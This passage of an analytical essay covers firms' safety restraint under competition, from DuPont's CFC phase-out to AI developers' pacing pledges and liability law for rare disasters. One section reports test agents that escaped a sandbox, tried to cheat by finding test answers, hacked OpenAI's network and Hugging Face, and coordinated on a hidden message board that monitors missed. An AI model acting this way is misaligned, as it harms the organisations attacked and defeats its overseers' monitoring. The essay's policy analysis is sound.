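| 24 March 1988 | A scientific panel reports losses over the northern hemisphere too | Announces a complete phase-out |

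DuPont said it had followed the science. In 1986, two of its scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, had modelled the effect of growing CFC production and found that it would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. McFarland was the only industry member of the panel that reported in March 1988. He and Steed then recommended ending almost all production, and senior managers agreed within a week. A DuPont official told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects during that week.

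Maxwell and Briscoe give a commercial explanation. Demand for CFCs in American spray cans had collapsed in the 1970s, and inflation-adjusted prices then stayed flat for more than a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and few firms had the skill to make them. DuPont had identified several by the late 1970s, but customers would not pay the higher price while they could still buy CFCs. The substitutes would have a market only if governments restricted CFCs.

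Suppose a producer earns 10 from CFCs. It would earn 15 from substitutes if every producer had to switch, but only 2 if it switched alone, because its customers would buy CFCs from its rivals. Each producer then keeps making CFCs, although all would gain from a common rule. DuPont had already seen American producers lose an estimated 20% of the global market because of national restrictions on CFCs in spray cans, while European companies went on selling CFCs for the same use.

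DuPont preferred a treaty to stricter American law, and it backed the Montreal Protocol of 1987. EPA's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993) summarises the protocol as a commitment to halve production of certain CFCs by 1998. DuPont's support depended on assurances that European producers would gain no advantage. Those producers suspected that DuPont had made a breakthrough in substitutes. DuPont was asking governments for a public rule, whereas the Justice Department accused American carmakers in 1969 of agreeing privately to delay emissions equipment.

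The scientific explanation best accounts for the timing of DuPont's announcement in March 1988. On 4 March, the company's chairman told senators in a letter, reproduced in the campaign document *Du Pont*, that the evidence did not justify dramatic cuts. Only the panel's report and the reaction to it came between that letter and the announcement 20 days later. But science alone does not explain why, since 1986, DuPont had wanted limits that would also bind its competitors.

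Commercial interest alone does not explain DuPont's support for a ban on CFCs either, because substitutes were potentially more profitable in 1980 too, when the company was fighting regulation. By 1986 the ozone hole had alarmed the public, and DuPont's allies expected strict American rules unless the industry acted. Smith (1998), in *Ethics of Du Pont's CFC Strategy 1975–1995*, found that management had been consistent throughout, so new leadership was not the reason for the change. The evidence and the threat of regulation made the CFC business look doomed, and substitutes gave DuPont a profitable replacement. A producer without substitutes to sell would have had much less reason to support a ban.

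The profits were also less certain than they look in retrospect. When DuPont announced the phase-out, its officials thought alternatives for key uses were at least five years away, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*, and foreign competitors were working on their own substitutes. DuPont introduced its first new refrigerants in 1991, sooner than expected. But electronics companies switched to water-based cleaning instead of waiting for a substitute, and Congress taxed windfall profits on CFCs and restricted some replacement chemicals. A company that cared only about profit could still have taken this risk, because CFCs had little future.

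### What case histories leave out

Historians and investigators usually choose cases because of how they ended, which can make warnings look more reliable than they are. Suppose engineers object to 300 of every 1,000 product launches, and 10 launches end in disaster, including 9 that engineers had opposed. Someone who studies only the disasters will find an ignored warning in 90% of them, but only 3% of the launches that engineers opposed (9 out of 300) ended in disaster. A manager who overruled an objection might have been careless or might have had good reasons, and researchers cannot tell which is more common by studying only the disasters.

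Hindsight also makes uncertain evidence look clear. In 1983, scientists had just reduced their estimate of ozone loss from more than 10% to between 2% and 4%, and an observer might have praised DuPont's patience. By 1988, the same patience looked like obstruction. Kodak's critics know that digital cameras replaced film, but its managers in 1975 had to guess whether this would take five years or thirty.

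Successful suppression leaves little trace, so historians depend on surviving company papers, such as the memoranda from which Clark reconstructed AT&T's reasons. Standard Oil bought the rights to an oil additive that was cheaper and better than its own, and an internal memo advised retiring the rival additive quickly and quietly. Congressional hearings on patents made the memo public in the 1940s. But the American Institute of Physics' *HOPI Final report*, which covers 15 companies including Kodak and the successor to Bell Laboratories, found that valuable records of industrial research are often scattered and lost.

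The surviving evidence also comes largely from people with something to defend. Shih was judging his own colleagues, and DuPont's officials had good reason to say that they had followed the science. Documents written before the outcome are more trustworthy, but a manager who wants to stop a project for one reason may write down another that is easier to justify.

Comparing firms that faced the same choice would reduce some of these problems, because it can help separate the effect of a firm's decisions from that of the technology and the market. Fujifilm had much the same skills as Kodak and the same declining product, but moved successfully into other complex materials. European chemical companies read the same ozone research as DuPont but accepted limits more reluctantly.

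## What AI companies have done under competition

In 2022 Google and Anthropic each had a working chatbot and chose not to release it. OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November, and by the end of March 2023 Google and Anthropic had both begun offering theirs. The three firms had similar technology but acted differently, so their choices allow some comparison.

### Chatbots before and after ChatGPT

Two Google researchers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, pressed the company to release their chatbot to the public. Executives refused because it did not meet Google's standards for safety and fairness, The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023. Both men left in 2021 and founded a chatbot company, Character.AI. Two weeks after ChatGPT appeared, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that Google had much more reputation to lose and had to move "more conservatively than a small startup",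 according to CNBC.

The replacement effect also gave Google a commercial reason to wait. Google earned most of its revenue from advertising, much of it shown next to search results, and someone who gets a complete answer from a chatbot has less reason to click on an ad.

Google responded to ChatGPT by changing its policy within weeks. The New York Times reported in January 2023 that an internal presentation proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk the company would accept. Google opened its chatbot, Bard, to the public on 21 March. According to Bloomberg, some employees who tested Bard had asked the company not to launch it, and a manager, Jen Gennai, overruled reviewers who thought it was not ready. Gennai replied that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and passed it to senior executives, who chose a limited, experimental launch.

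Competition is the obvious explanation for Google's release of its own chatbot after ChatGPT, but Google also had reason to lower its estimate of the risk to its reputation. Millions of people had used ChatGPT and seen its mistakes, and OpenAI had suffered little for them. A rival's launch gives a firm more to lose by waiting, and it also provides evidence about the danger without the firm having to take the risk itself. Google's record alone is not enough to tell these two effects apart.

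Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in the spring of 2022 but did not release it then. The company wrote in *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023) that it had put safety research ahead of a public release and did not want to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, who was then on OpenAI's board, discussed Anthropic's decision to hold back its chatbot in *Decoding Intentions* (2023) as an example of a costly signal. A signal is costly if a company that did not mean what it said would lose too much by sending it. Anthropic gave up the chance to launch the first popular chatbot, so its restraint is better evidence of its intentions than a statement would have been. But Anthropic held back only until a rival released a chatbot, and its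 restraint did not prevent the rush that followed.

### The restricted release of Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company declined to sell it to the general public. It gave about 50 organisations, including its competitor Google, access to the model so that they could repair important software before attackers had similar tools. It also offered up to $100 million in free use.

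The decision cost Anthropic sales, but it is hard to say how many, because the model was so expensive to run that the company might have had to ration it anyway, and the announcement advertised Anthropic's technical lead to business customers. A restricted release reduces the danger from a model in use, which Gan calls a state hazard, but not the danger from training the next one, which Gan calls a step hazard.

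### Written commitments and their exceptions

OpenAI's main safety policy is its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the safeguards a model needs before release. When OpenAI revised the policy in April 2025, it said that if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It promised first to confirm that the risk had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

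OpenAI's reason was that an unguarded rival system raises the danger for everybody and limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This argument is strong for misuse, because a criminal who wants help with a cyberattack needs only one unguarded model, and a second adds little danger. The argument is weak when the danger is that a developer loses control of its own system. If two developers each have an independent 5% chance of causing a disaster by losing control, the chance of at least one disaster is 9.75% (1 − 0.95²), so the second developer's carelessness adds 4.75 percentage points, almost as much as the first's.

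Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar exception in a footnote. But Anthropic had also made a stronger commitment, to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them (Axios, *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*, 2026). It removed this commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic said the world could become less safe if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, because "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". In its new policy, Anthropic promises to report publicly on risk at regular intervals and to at least match its competitors' safety efforts. It would still delay development if it believed that it was the leader and that the risk of catastrophe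 was significant.

Whether a company reduces the risk by slowing down alone depends on how much developers differ. In Gan's model, developers are equally careful, and one that slows down alone still reduces the risk. Slowing down alone can increase the risk only if the company that takes the lead is considerably more dangerous than the one that gives it up. Anthropic believes its rivals are that much more dangerous, though each of them may think the same of Anthropic.

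A promise to pause does not restrict a company until it has to pause. Anthropic dropped its promise when models were becoming much more dangerous, which suggests that it would not have paused when the promise required it. However, a company that expected to break its promise could have stayed silent and kept the credit for making it. Anthropic instead announced the change and drew criticism that it must have expected.

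### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several models could exploit software flaws, in an environment that was supposed to be isolated from the internet. Agents based on the models escaped, attacked parts of OpenAI's research network, and then broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents as trying to cheat by finding the answers to the test.

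Agents that were supposed to work separately created a hidden message board to share discoveries and divide the work. Some agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board.

An internal team at OpenAI noticed the message board and unauthorised internet access in late May, but the people who dealt with a related failure in early July did not know what the team had seen. They closed some of the routes the agents had used and let the tests resume. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI's own alarm led it to investigate. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of models in many training runs, but not in these tests. It later calculated that its current monitors would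 have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

Poor information explains this better than calculated risk-taking does. OpenAI had the relevant facts, but they were in different departments, much as Cyert and March would expect. Its account does not list competition among the causes, but a company has little reason to publish evidence that it rushed.

In response, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which models learn from rewards. OpenAI also kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and moved staff to safety work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites experts who put the computing cost of the investigation at $4 million to $15 million, which is small for OpenAI. The lost time probably mattered more, but outsiders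 cannot measure it without knowing the original schedule.

OpenAI also delayed Astra, a model that had not taken part in the attack, because of its cyberattack capabilities. Axios thought this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models for that reason. The delay was short, and by November the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, among the three strongest models.

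Some people suspected other motives. One suggestion in an online discussion, *OpenAI claims to have paused frontier RL training for now*, was that the pause gave the company an excuse for disappointing its investors. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that several senior safety staff, including the head of safety systems, had recently left OpenAI. Toner nevertheless considered the pause a good sign. She argued that pacing means developers take enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, and that it doesn't require a delay of a fixed length.

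### Calls to slow down together

Hassabis and Amodei said in January 2026 that they would prefer slower AI development, and Amodei named China as the obstacle. He argued at Davos that if America stopped selling advanced chips to China, the competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was confident that they could work it out.

After the Hugging Face incident, company leaders made more definite proposals. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described OpenAI's appeals in early September. A few days later, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and the Hugging Face attack had shown how a group of agents could behave. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of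 billions of dollars in damage. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could not have learned much about alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from the weak models of the time. He argued that even an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk.

Amodei proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would seek an agreement with China. Anthropic committed itself only to the first. The second needs government help, partly because competitors who agree to slow down may break antitrust law. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, reports that Amodei wanted a waiver.

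OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and xAI's head, Elon Musk, supported Dario Amodei's proposal to slow down within hours. *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development* (2026) adds that he expected the shift towards safety to require some sacrifice and thought it worth making.

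Such agreement is weak evidence of what the companies will do, because even the company most determined to race could sincerely support a rule that binds everyone. The evaluators matter more, because they could tell rivals and governments how fast a company is really moving. Fudenberg and Koh found that firms benefit from committing to this kind of disclosure.

Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the evaluators could do this work. He points out that supervisors work inside banks because the law requires it. Evaluators whom a company admits voluntarily will earn far less than the staff they watch, and many will hope to work there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books. The comparison is strongest where a company can end the arrangement whenever it likes.

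On 29 September the White House published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker NVIDIA, and by OpenAI's president. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the agreement's four layers of control. Companies should monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use. An internal team and an independent outsider should each check that the monitoring works, and a board committee should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

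None of these controls limits speed, so racing continues in Gan's model of the Accord. The Accord is also voluntary. President Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarised its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

The controls could still prevent some accidents. If OpenAI had checked in June that its monitors covered every risky test, it might have found the gap that let the agents go unnoticed. Such a check improves a company's information but does not change what it gains by being first.

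### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model. The delay would last at least six weeks, from November to January, and give Anthropic time to improve the model's alignment and protect it better against theft. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces the passage announcing the delay in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

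Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from building stronger models to projects such as alignment. Amodei adds that the company has begun working with the outside evaluators he promised in September. Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research on making later models more capable. Amodei described this wait as an experiment and proposed that the law require 60 to 90 days.

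Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. The table shows the median results, as reported by Lifland (2026) in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*. The figures for waiting periods assume that the waits apply for as long as AI is speeding up its own development.

| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
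| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day waiting period | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5 to 5 months |

The six-week delay has so little effect because Anthropic stopped only one activity. Its researchers can keep looking for better methods, test them on a smaller scale, and use what they find when the large run begins. Lifland thinks the estimate of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) finds that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. The paper uses the AI Futures Project's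 model, so its result does not independently confirm the project's estimates. Both delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for.

The estimates also affect how much Anthropic appears to have sacrificed. In Gan's model, finishing six weeks later than two equal rivals lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to 31%, and finishing only 2 or 3 days later hardly changes it. A delay that barely slows dangerous capabilities therefore hardly reduces Anthropic's chance of winning the long race, though Anthropic may still lose sales if its next product arrives six weeks late.

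Investors did not seem worried by the delay. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news. This is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the price that morning. Investors may also have thought the delay made an expensive accident or a harsh law less likely.

### Releases in the same months

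The companies' product releases did not visibly slow in the autumn of 2026. Google released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, and Artificial Analysis reported that it was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, roughly the time since Google had signed the Accord. Meta introduced two powerful models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, on 12 October and had added a cheaper one by 9 November. Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, the same month it postponed its next round of pretraining.

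However, a model released in November reflects training decisions the company made months earlier, so a slowdown that began in September might not show in releases until 2027. Some of the new models were also cheaper versions that did not advance the frontier. The number of releases is therefore better evidence of the companies' commercial priorities than of the pace of their research.

OpenAI's pause fits this pattern. In a post relayed by the website traeai, Altman wrote that the company still expected to release "great new models soon" and that the pause would affect later ones. Both OpenAI and Anthropic postponed future products and kept selling their current ones. A company would do this if it wanted to be careful without giving customers a reason to leave, but it is also the least expensive way to look careful.

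### Two readings of Anthropic's conduct

Amodei defends Anthropic by saying that it leads a "race to the top". He argues that when Anthropic shows a safety practice is possible, employees, customers and journalists begin to expect it, so other companies adopt it. He asks recruits who joined because of a particular practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that being at the front gives a company more influence over the others but also speeds up the whole field.

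There is some evidence that AI companies adopt each other's safety practices. Anthropic published its first policy on catastrophic risks in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. In 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman promised almost immediately to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. However, the practices that spread fastest have been cheap to adopt, and weaker standards can spread too, since each company's exceptions refer to what its rivals do.

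On 18 November, signatories of a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research organisation, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its commitment to pause. The signatories, who included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, probably had several different complaints, since The Next Web reported that they ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster progress.

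The statement came out a day before Anthropic's shares began trading. The company raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but had written in September that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also argued that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. This is less true of the waiting period proposed in November, which would restrict the leading company most because it would apply to models well beyond the existing frontier.

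Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that the race to the top exists but thinks it comes with a race to superintelligence, and that Anthropic draws others into both. He considers the safety standards at the "top" far too low to justify this. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Amodei's offer is like slowing down to 85. Lifland wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible while America seeks an agreement with China.

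Much of this disagreement is about how Anthropic's presence in the race affects the odds that AI turns out well, which nobody has measured. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, supposes that AI has an 80% chance of turning out well if Anthropic develops it quickly and 60% if anyone else does. If Anthropic competes with two equal rivals and wins a third of the time, the overall chance is 66.7%, which is 6.7 percentage points higher than if it drops out. But if its departure would slow the field enough to raise the rivals' 60% by more than that, Anthropic would do more good by leaving. Amodei thinks his company's influence on others outweighs the speed it adds, and Mowshowitz thinks the opposite.

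### What would tell the readings apart

Public statements do not show whether a company is sincere, because a cynical company would also ask for rules that bind its rivals. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait but wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. That difference does not show hypocrisy, since a company that waits alone falls behind its rivals.

How the training delay ends should be more informative. Anthropic said its next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than the company had. If Anthropic publishes that standard and keeps waiting past January if it hasn't met it, the delay was a safety measure. If pretraining starts on schedule and nobody outside the company can check what improved, critics will have good reason to regard the six weeks as just a gap in the training schedule.

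Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and needed its computers for the next stage, in which case it gave up nothing by pausing. Evaluators with the same access as employees should be able to settle this from records of how the company used its computing power between November and January. They could also check whether the 100 reassigned staff stay in safety work after the delay ends. A critical report from these evaluators would itself be informative, especially if Anthropic let them publish it and then kept them on.

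It would also help to see what the other developers copy. If OpenAI and Google adopt waiting periods of their own, the race to the top can spread measures that require a commercial sacrifice. If they use Anthropic's delay to catch up, Amodei may be sincere but wrong about his company's influence.

The hardest test of Anthropic's sincerity would come if it fell behind. Anthropic described its waiting period as an experiment, so it can end the wait without breaking a promise, and in its 2026 policy it promises a delay only while it considers itself the leader. A company that kept its restrictions for several months after a less careful rival overtook it would be accepting a disadvantage that an insincere company would avoid.

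## The economics of liability for rare disasters

A company cannot drop its legal liability when a rival overtakes it, as it can a voluntary restriction. If it expects to pay for the harm it causes, caution is in its own interest. Liability works fairly well for frequent accidents of moderate size. But the harm from a rare disaster can be many times what the company owns, so the prospect of paying does much less to encourage caution.

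### Negligence and strict liability

A negligence rule makes a company pay only for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, while strict liability makes it pay for the harm it causes whether or not it took care.

The best-known test of reasonable care comes from *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge. In January 1944 the Anna C broke loose in New York harbour, hit a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge's hull, and sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner's duty depends on the probability that the barge will break away (P), the injury it would then do (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits the precautions is liable if B < PL. Hand decided that someone should have been aboard during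 working hours, and made the barge's owner bear a third of the damage from the sinking.

If a precaution only reduces the risk, it makes sense to compare its cost with the expected harm it prevents. The earlier project earns a company 10 and has a 1% chance of causing 5,000 of harm to other people. Suppose a precaution costing 6 would halve that risk. It would reduce the expected harm by 0.5% of 5,000, or 25, which is more than it costs, so a company that skips it is negligent.

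The economist Steven Shavell (1980), in *Strict Liability versus Negligence*, showed that both rules lead a firm to take proper care, but only strict liability also makes it consider whether to go ahead at all. A firm rich enough to pay for all the harm would take the precaution under either rule. Under negligence, it would then owe nothing if the disaster happened anyway, so it would go ahead and keep 10 − 6 = 4, while the remaining expected harm of 25 would fall on the victims. Under strict liability, the firm would have to count that 25 as well, so it would expect to lose 21 and would abandon the project. In Shavell's own example, if careful taxi drivers owe nothing for accidents, fares leave out the cost of injuries to pedestrians, and people take too many taxis.

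This difference matters for a dangerous technology because the main decision is often whether to build it. The law professor Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that under current American law, declining to build an AI system does not count as a reasonable precaution, so a victim has to identify something else the developer should have done.

Strict liability has its own weakness when victims can also affect the risk. Pedestrians who know drivers will compensate them have no reason to walk less along dangerous roads. Shavell proves that no rule based on care and harm can give both sides the right incentive to limit their activity. This weakness matters little when the victims are bystanders who could not have avoided the harm.

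American courts generally reserve strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, argues against requiring that the activity be uncommon. If courts apply that requirement literally, a dangerous technology could become exempt from strict liability once it is widely used.

### When the firm cannot pay

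A company that owns only 200, as in the original example, expects to pay 2 without the precaution. Under strict liability, taking the precaution would lower this to 1, saving the company 1. Under negligence, it would free the company from liability, saving it 2. Since the precaution costs 6, the company won't take it under either rule, even though it would save other people 25.

A firm that cannot pay the damages a court could award is called judgment-proof. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, found that such firms take too little care and start too many risky projects. The table shows what firms of different sizes would do with this project. Society is best off if no firm goes ahead, because even with the precaution the project costs 31 (6 for the precaution and 25 in expected harm) and earns 10.

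| What the firm owns | Under negligence | Under strict liability |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | Goes ahead without the precaution | Goes ahead without the precaution |
| 800 | Goes ahead with the precaution | Goes ahead without the precaution |
| 5,000 or more | Goes ahead with the precaution | Does not go ahead |

The middle row illustrates Shavell's finding that the problem is milder under negligence than under strict liability. Under negligence, a firm that owns 800 can avoid an expected payment of 8 by spending 6 on precautions. Under strict liability, the same spending would reduce its expected payment by only 4. Shavell's ranking depends on precautions taking effort rather than money a court could seize. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds that if precautions cost money, firms can take more care under strict liability than under negligence.

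Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?* that once a disaster would bankrupt the firm, the size of the disaster also stops mattering to the firm. The company that owns 200 expects to pay 2 whether the harm would be 5,000 or 5 million.

Even a rich firm may never pay for the harm it causes. Under limited liability, shareholders lose only what they invested, so a large company can limit its losses by putting a dangerous project in a small subsidiary. Harm may take decades to appear, as it did with leaded petrol, and the company may have closed by then. Victims may also be unable to prove who harmed them, and the worst disasters would leave no court to hear the case. Suppose a firm with assets of 5,000 has an even chance of still existing when the harm appears, and victims can prove the cause one time in four. Its expected payment without the precaution falls from 50 to about 6, and it goes ahead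 even under strict liability.

### Making firms insure

An insurer that knew the risk would charge the company at least 50 for full cover, or 25 if the company took the precaution. A company required to buy this insurance would not go ahead with a project that earns 10. But it would not buy the insurance voluntarily, because it would pay 50 to avoid an expected loss of 2. In Shavell's example, a firm with $30,000 could cause $100,000 of harm, so seven-tenths of its premium would pay for losses that it would otherwise leave to the victims.

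Compulsory insurance improves safety only if insurers can see how careful their customers are. Suppose a firm owns 2,000 and has a better project, which earns 80 and carries the same risk. Without insurance, the firm would take the precaution under strict liability, because it costs 6 and reduces the firm's expected payment by 10. If the law requires full insurance but the insurer cannot check for the precaution, the premium is 50 whether or not the firm takes it. The firm then skips the precaution to save 6, and the expected harm doubles from 25 to 50. Shavell thought insurers could easily check whether a firm had installed a safety device, but would find it harder to judge how well it trained its staff.

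The law could instead require firms to own enough to pay for a disaster. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, warns that this may exclude firms that ought to take part in an activity. The project that earns 80 is worth doing with the precaution, but a rule requiring 5,000 in assets would stop the firm that owns 2,000. Governments can also make parent companies pay for harm their subsidiaries cause, threaten managers with prison, or order firms to take particular precautions. An order solves the problem of care, but a firm that obeys it still does not pay for the remaining harm, so it may go ahead with projects that are not worth the risk.

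*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites evidence from oil drilling that compulsory insurance can improve outcomes. For AI, such insurance is hard to find. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) reports that insurers appear to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies. According to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026), Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. Anthropic also disclosed that insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a very small loss compared with such a catastrophe. A law requiring insurance that nobody sold would effectively ban the activity it was meant to cover.

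### The nuclear precedent

The American nuclear industry faced the same shortage of insurance in the 1950s. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which limited how much a power company could owe for an accident. The aim was to encourage private investment, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fact sheet *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In 2024 Congress extended the law for another 40 years (Morgan Lewis, *Congress Gives 40 Year Extension for Price Anderson Nuclear Liability Framework*, 2024).

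The money for victims comes in layers. The owner of each plant buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all the reactors in the scheme must pay a second premium, up to a fixed amount per reactor, wherever the accident happened. They pay it only after an accident. The table uses figures from the Congressional Research Service (2025).

| Source of money | Amount per reactor | Total |
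|---|---|---|
| Private insurance for the plant where the accident happened | – | $0.5 billion |
| Payments for 95 reactors after the accident | $158 million | $15.0 billion |
| Surcharge of up to 5% on those payments | $7.9 million | $0.8 billion |
| All sources | | $16.3 billion |

If a nuclear accident uses up the available insurance money, Congress has promised only to consider whether more relief is needed, according to the NRC's *Nuclear Insurance*. If an accident did $100 billion of damage, the owner of the failed reactor would contribute at most $165.9 million for that reactor, less than 0.2% of the damage. About $84 billion would have no guaranteed source of funding.

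The Act therefore secures compensation for moderately large accidents better than it deters very large ones. The owner would also lose an expensive reactor, which may be a stronger reason for care than the payment. But the pool gives the other owners a financial interest in each plant's safety. A company with ten reactors could owe $1.66 billion for an accident at a competitor's plant, so it has good reason to want that plant inspected.

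*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for frontier AI. Developers would be strictly liable, up to a limit, for events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. Victims would claim only against the developer, which would have to carry insurance. Trout expects insurers to study the risks, monitor developers and lobby for stricter regulation, as they did in nuclear power. Insurers would also offer some protection against the unilateralist's curse, because the most optimistic company would have to persuade someone else that its system was safe.

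An AI pool would have far fewer members. If there were four developers, each would have to owe $3.75 billion to raise the $15 billion that 95 reactors provide. A careful developer would also pay for a reckless one's disaster, unless the charges depended on how dangerous each company's systems were. Reactors change slowly, so what an insurer learns from inspecting one remains useful for years. An inspection of an AI model is unlikely to remain useful that long, because companies replace their models every few months.

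### Charging for disasters before they happen

Even with insurance and pooling, some disasters are too large for anyone to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from such disasters. He proposes that when a smaller, related accident occurs, courts charge the developer punitive damages for having risked a disaster of this size, on top of compensation for the actual harm.

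Suppose a project has a 1% chance of a disaster costing 5,000, for which nobody could collect damages. It also has a 10% chance of a smaller accident that has the same cause and costs 20. Ordinary damages for the smaller accident would average only 2. If the court adds 500 to the damages each time the smaller accident happens, the developer expects to pay another 50, which equals the expected harm from the disaster. A developer that owns 200 could not pay the full 520, so Weil would also require insurance, with more coverage for systems with more dangerous capabilities. An insurer can cover 520 much more easily than 5,000. Weil would also apply strict liability, so that victims would not have to prove carelessness.

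The plan depends on smaller accidents being much more common than disasters. If smaller accidents also had a 1% chance, the court would have to add 5,000, and the developer's inability to pay would be as serious a problem as before. Weil concedes that his framework would work poorly if warning accidents were rare, or if company leaders expected them to be.

Developers might also learn to prevent the smaller accidents without making a disaster less likely. A company could train its models not to do anything embarrassing in public, for example, while leaving the underlying fault in place. Weil would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. A court would then have to judge how one precaution affects both the risk of the smaller harm and the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

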